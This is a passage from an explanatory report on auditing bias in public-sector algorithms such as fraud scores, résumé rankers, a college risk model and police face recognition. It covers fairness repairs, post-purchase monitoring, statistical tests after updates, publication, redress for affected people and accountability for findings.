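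The researchers then reran both methods, this time treating the group with the lowest predicted success rate as disadvantaged. Bias mitigation changed no predictions, but the reject option cut the gap in flags to about 9 points and the gap in missed students from 12.5 points to under 4. However, the published rates imply that with this change the system missed roughly 500 more struggling domestic students and 280 fewer international ones. Even so, this is the most encouraging result in the study. The researchers found the mistake with only the model's outputs, group labels and past outcomes, so a college with a competent analyst could find it too.

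Results for the smallest group need particular care. Only 42 students in the test had a non-binary or unknown gender. Among those who were successful, the share correctly identified appeared to rise from 67% to 72% with the reject option. The published rates imply that 18 of the 42 were successful, so the rise represents one additional student.

The study covers a single college and a simulated vendor. The researchers couldn't compare the replica's predictions with those of the real system, and they don't expect the exact rates to carry over. Their definition of an unsuccessful student includes people who failed, ran out of money or transferred. They also adapted several published methods to work without access to the model, so other versions might behave differently. The mistake about group size could easily recur elsewhere, because it depends on an assumption in the software and not on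 this college's students.

Adjusting a system's outputs can narrow gaps between groups. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a method that sets a separate cut-off for each group, using several models and seven independent data sources. The method narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of 14 cases where the gap was initially large, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where there was almost none. The five failures in the large-gap cases disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, or chose the cut-offs on data that the model hadn't learned from.

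In one of Narla's apparent successes, a loan model initially predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest. Adjusting the model brought the ratio to 0.97, but it then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every group, up from under 4%, when only 20% actually defaulted. The new cut-offs also served a different accuracy goal, which may explain part of the rise. After a repair, an agency should therefore check each group's own rates and the overall rate.

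Since 1991, American law has barred employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on job-related tests, so the county would need legal advice before trying separate cut-offs on its résumé ranker.

### Monitoring after purchase

Federal purchasing procedures don't usually provide for continuous monitoring after a contract is awarded, according to *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024), so an agency that wants monitoring has to plan it.

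Before the county accepts the product, it should record a baseline that includes the counts by group, the version and the threshold. It should also store the test cases so it can run them again. It can then compare each month's logs with the baseline. Dated results also show trends that an average hides, such as the shrinking gender gap in Barcelona's shortlists.

The county also needs a rule for when to investigate a change. *KAISEN* (2026), which covers medical risk models, warns that fairness can worsen while overall performance looks stable. It judges alert rules by how often they give false alarms and how long they take to detect a real change. If the county ran four independent comparisons a month, each at the 5% level, it would have a 91% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

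Narla uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, which adds up small excesses over time. Each period, the monitor takes the gap between groups' selection rates, subtracts 0.11 and adds what remains to a running total. It raises an alert when the total passes 0.1. If the county's monthly gaps were 0.13, 0.15, 0.14 and 0.16, the excesses would be 0.02, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.05, and the alert would come in the fourth month. A rule that required a single month above 0.20 would not have raised an alert. Narla has tested this only on simulated changes, and in one of them the gap rose from 0.01 to nearly 0.13 without setting off an alert before the simulation ended. The county would have to tune the 0.11 and 0.1 settings to its own data.

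Complaints can point to faults that nobody thought to measure. Three complaints from widowed claimants with foreign pensions are too few for a statistical test, but they are a good reason to run 200 such claims through the test copy. The county should record the group, product version and result for every complaint and appeal. A lack of complaints proves little, because most people never learn that software flagged them.

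The county should repeat the test for every update. Before renewing the contract, it should run a full audit again, using new cases and re-examining what the system predicts. This audit should start about nine months before the contract ends. That allows a month for the audit, 60 days for a repair and a month for the retest, with five months left to find another supplier if the repair fails.

### Is a change after an update just noise?

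Suppose the vendor has repaired the fraud score, and Group B's impact ratio has fallen to 1.30. Then the vendor releases an update. The county compares the three months before it with the three months after. The counts are invented:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Group A flagged | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 200 of 2,000 (10%) |
| Group B flagged | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |
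| Impact ratio | 1.30 | 1.60 |

The rise looks alarming. To test it, the county can use a standard formula for comparing two ratios from independent samples, given in *Epidemiology of Rounding Error*. It divides the difference between the logarithms of the ratios by their combined standard error. The separate standard errors are 0.106 and 0.099, so

z = ln(1.60 ÷ 1.30) ÷ √(0.106² + 0.099²) = 0.208 ÷ 0.145 = 1.43.

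A value of 1.96 or more would be significant at the usual 5% level. If the underlying ratio hadn't changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least this big about 15% of the time. The 95% interval for the change runs from a 7% fall in the ratio to a 63% rise, so the county can't tell whether the update affected it.

Waiting for more data would help, but it would expose more claimants to a possible fault. The county has a faster option if it kept the old version in its test copy. It can run that version on the 3,000 claims that arrived after the update, so both versions score the same people and any difference must come from the software. Suppose it gets these results:

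| | Both versions flag | Only the old version flags | Only the new version flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 190 | 10 | 10 |
| Group B | 120 | 10 | 40 |

The ratios are again 1.30 and 1.60, but now only the claims on which the versions disagree add uncertainty. The standard error of the change is

√(50 ÷ (130 × 160) + 20 ÷ (200 × 200)) = 0.054,

and the interval runs from an 11% rise to a 37% rise. If the county decided beforehand to act on any rise above 5%, it should now act. Its first step is to have staff check the 40 claims in Group B that only the new version flags. If 30 are faulty, the update may be catching real errors. If 30 are correct, the county should ask for the old version back.

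*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) studied how reliable such paired comparisons are by simulating thousands of audits. In one set of 2,000, a cautious method of calculating the interval gave 78 correct verdicts, 3 wrong ones and 1,919 inconclusive ones. Another method produced intervals of the same width from the same data, but gave 376 correct verdicts and 43 wrong ones. Thirteen of those wrong verdicts were that a gap had shrunk when it hadn't. An agency that keeps trying methods until one gives a clear answer will therefore sometimes get a false one. It should choose the method in advance and accept an inconclusive result.

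They also found that ignoring which group has the higher rate can make a change in the gap look smaller than it is. In one example, an update widened the gap from zero to 5 points, but the average estimate of the change was only about 3 points, because chance differences in either direction made the old version's gap look like 2. Keeping the gap's plus or minus sign avoids this error.

### Publishing the result

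Ceross and Zhu recommend that an audit of an update report the exact comparison, the data behind it, the uncertainty, the decision rule set beforehand, and each group's error rates under both versions. The county should add to the report what it decided to do, who is responsible, and when it will test again. It should merge or withhold counts so small that a neighbour could identify someone from them.

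Claimants under investigation need the findings immediately, while they can still appeal. Officials will often want to wait until the vendor has finished a repair, and their best argument is that an early announcement could lead people to contest correct flags, which would tie up staff. A short notice with the main figures, followed by the full report, seems a fair compromise. The agency itself should tell regulators immediately. The Home Office didn't do this when it found bias in its face searches, and the ICO complained.

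Agencies should publish inconclusive results too, and not describe them as evidence that a system is fair. Otherwise the public record will make systems look fairer than anyone has shown them to be.

### Redress for people already harmed

Repairing the system does not help the people it has already treated badly. In the first invented table, the score wrongly flagged 50 people in Group A and 100 in Group B. At Group A's false positive rate, about 48 people in Group B would have been wrongly flagged, so the disparity accounts for roughly 52 of the 100, but nobody can tell which 52. Since hardly any claimants could prove that bias caused their investigation, and all 150 had correct claims, offering redress to all of them is simpler and fairer than requiring each to prove bias.

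The county can use decision logs to find the affected claimants without waiting for complaints. It should write to each one, pay what it owes, and cover costs that the delay caused, such as late fees on rent. It should also correct its records. If a wrongly opened investigation stays on file, a caseworker may later hold it against the claimant, and the vendor may train the next version of the system on it.

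People a system failed to help are harder to compensate. The Ontario college could still call a struggling student in the second semester, but the county can't give an applicant a job someone else now holds. The county could instead invite people the ranker wrongly passed over to apply for the next vacancy, and have a recruiter read those applications in full.

Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues found that federal agencies and vendors are often unclear about who is responsible for redress. Because the agency made the decision, it should pay the claimant first and then recover what it can from the vendor, so that the claimant doesn't have to wait while the two argue.

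### Findings without an owner

Many findings lead nowhere because no particular person has to act on them. In its statement on the police database, the APCC said that people had known of system failures for some time, and that the absence of any proven harm was "more by luck than design". In August 2026 the data protection regulator was still urging police to improve senior oversight, accountability and record keeping for face recognition (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). Essex Police passed its accuracy and bias risks to a working group and a board. That is better than nothing, but each member of a committee can assume that someone else is dealing with the problem.

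For each finding, the county should name one official with the authority and budget to fix it, set a deadline, and decide in advance what happens if the deadline passes. Automatic suspension is the strongest default, because an official who wants to keep using the system then has to give written reasons.

This doesn't work if the agency can't operate without the vendor. Wilding and Boffey reported that British police ran more than half a million face searches on the national database between 2018 and 2024, and that the Home Office expected a replacement algorithm to be in use in 2026. Forces now have to wait until 2027 for it. An agency in that position can still raise the threshold, limit searches to serious crimes, or require a second officer to check each match, though these measures produce fewer leads or take more staff time.

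Governments get locked in to software by their contracts, and also because staff forget how to do the work without it. The county could switch off the fraud score for one week a year and have investigators choose claims by hand. It would learn how long it could manage without the vendor. If it also checked a random sample of that week's claims, it would find some of the errors that the score normally misses. Amsterdam didn't have this problem when it ended its pilot, because caseworkers were still doing the work.
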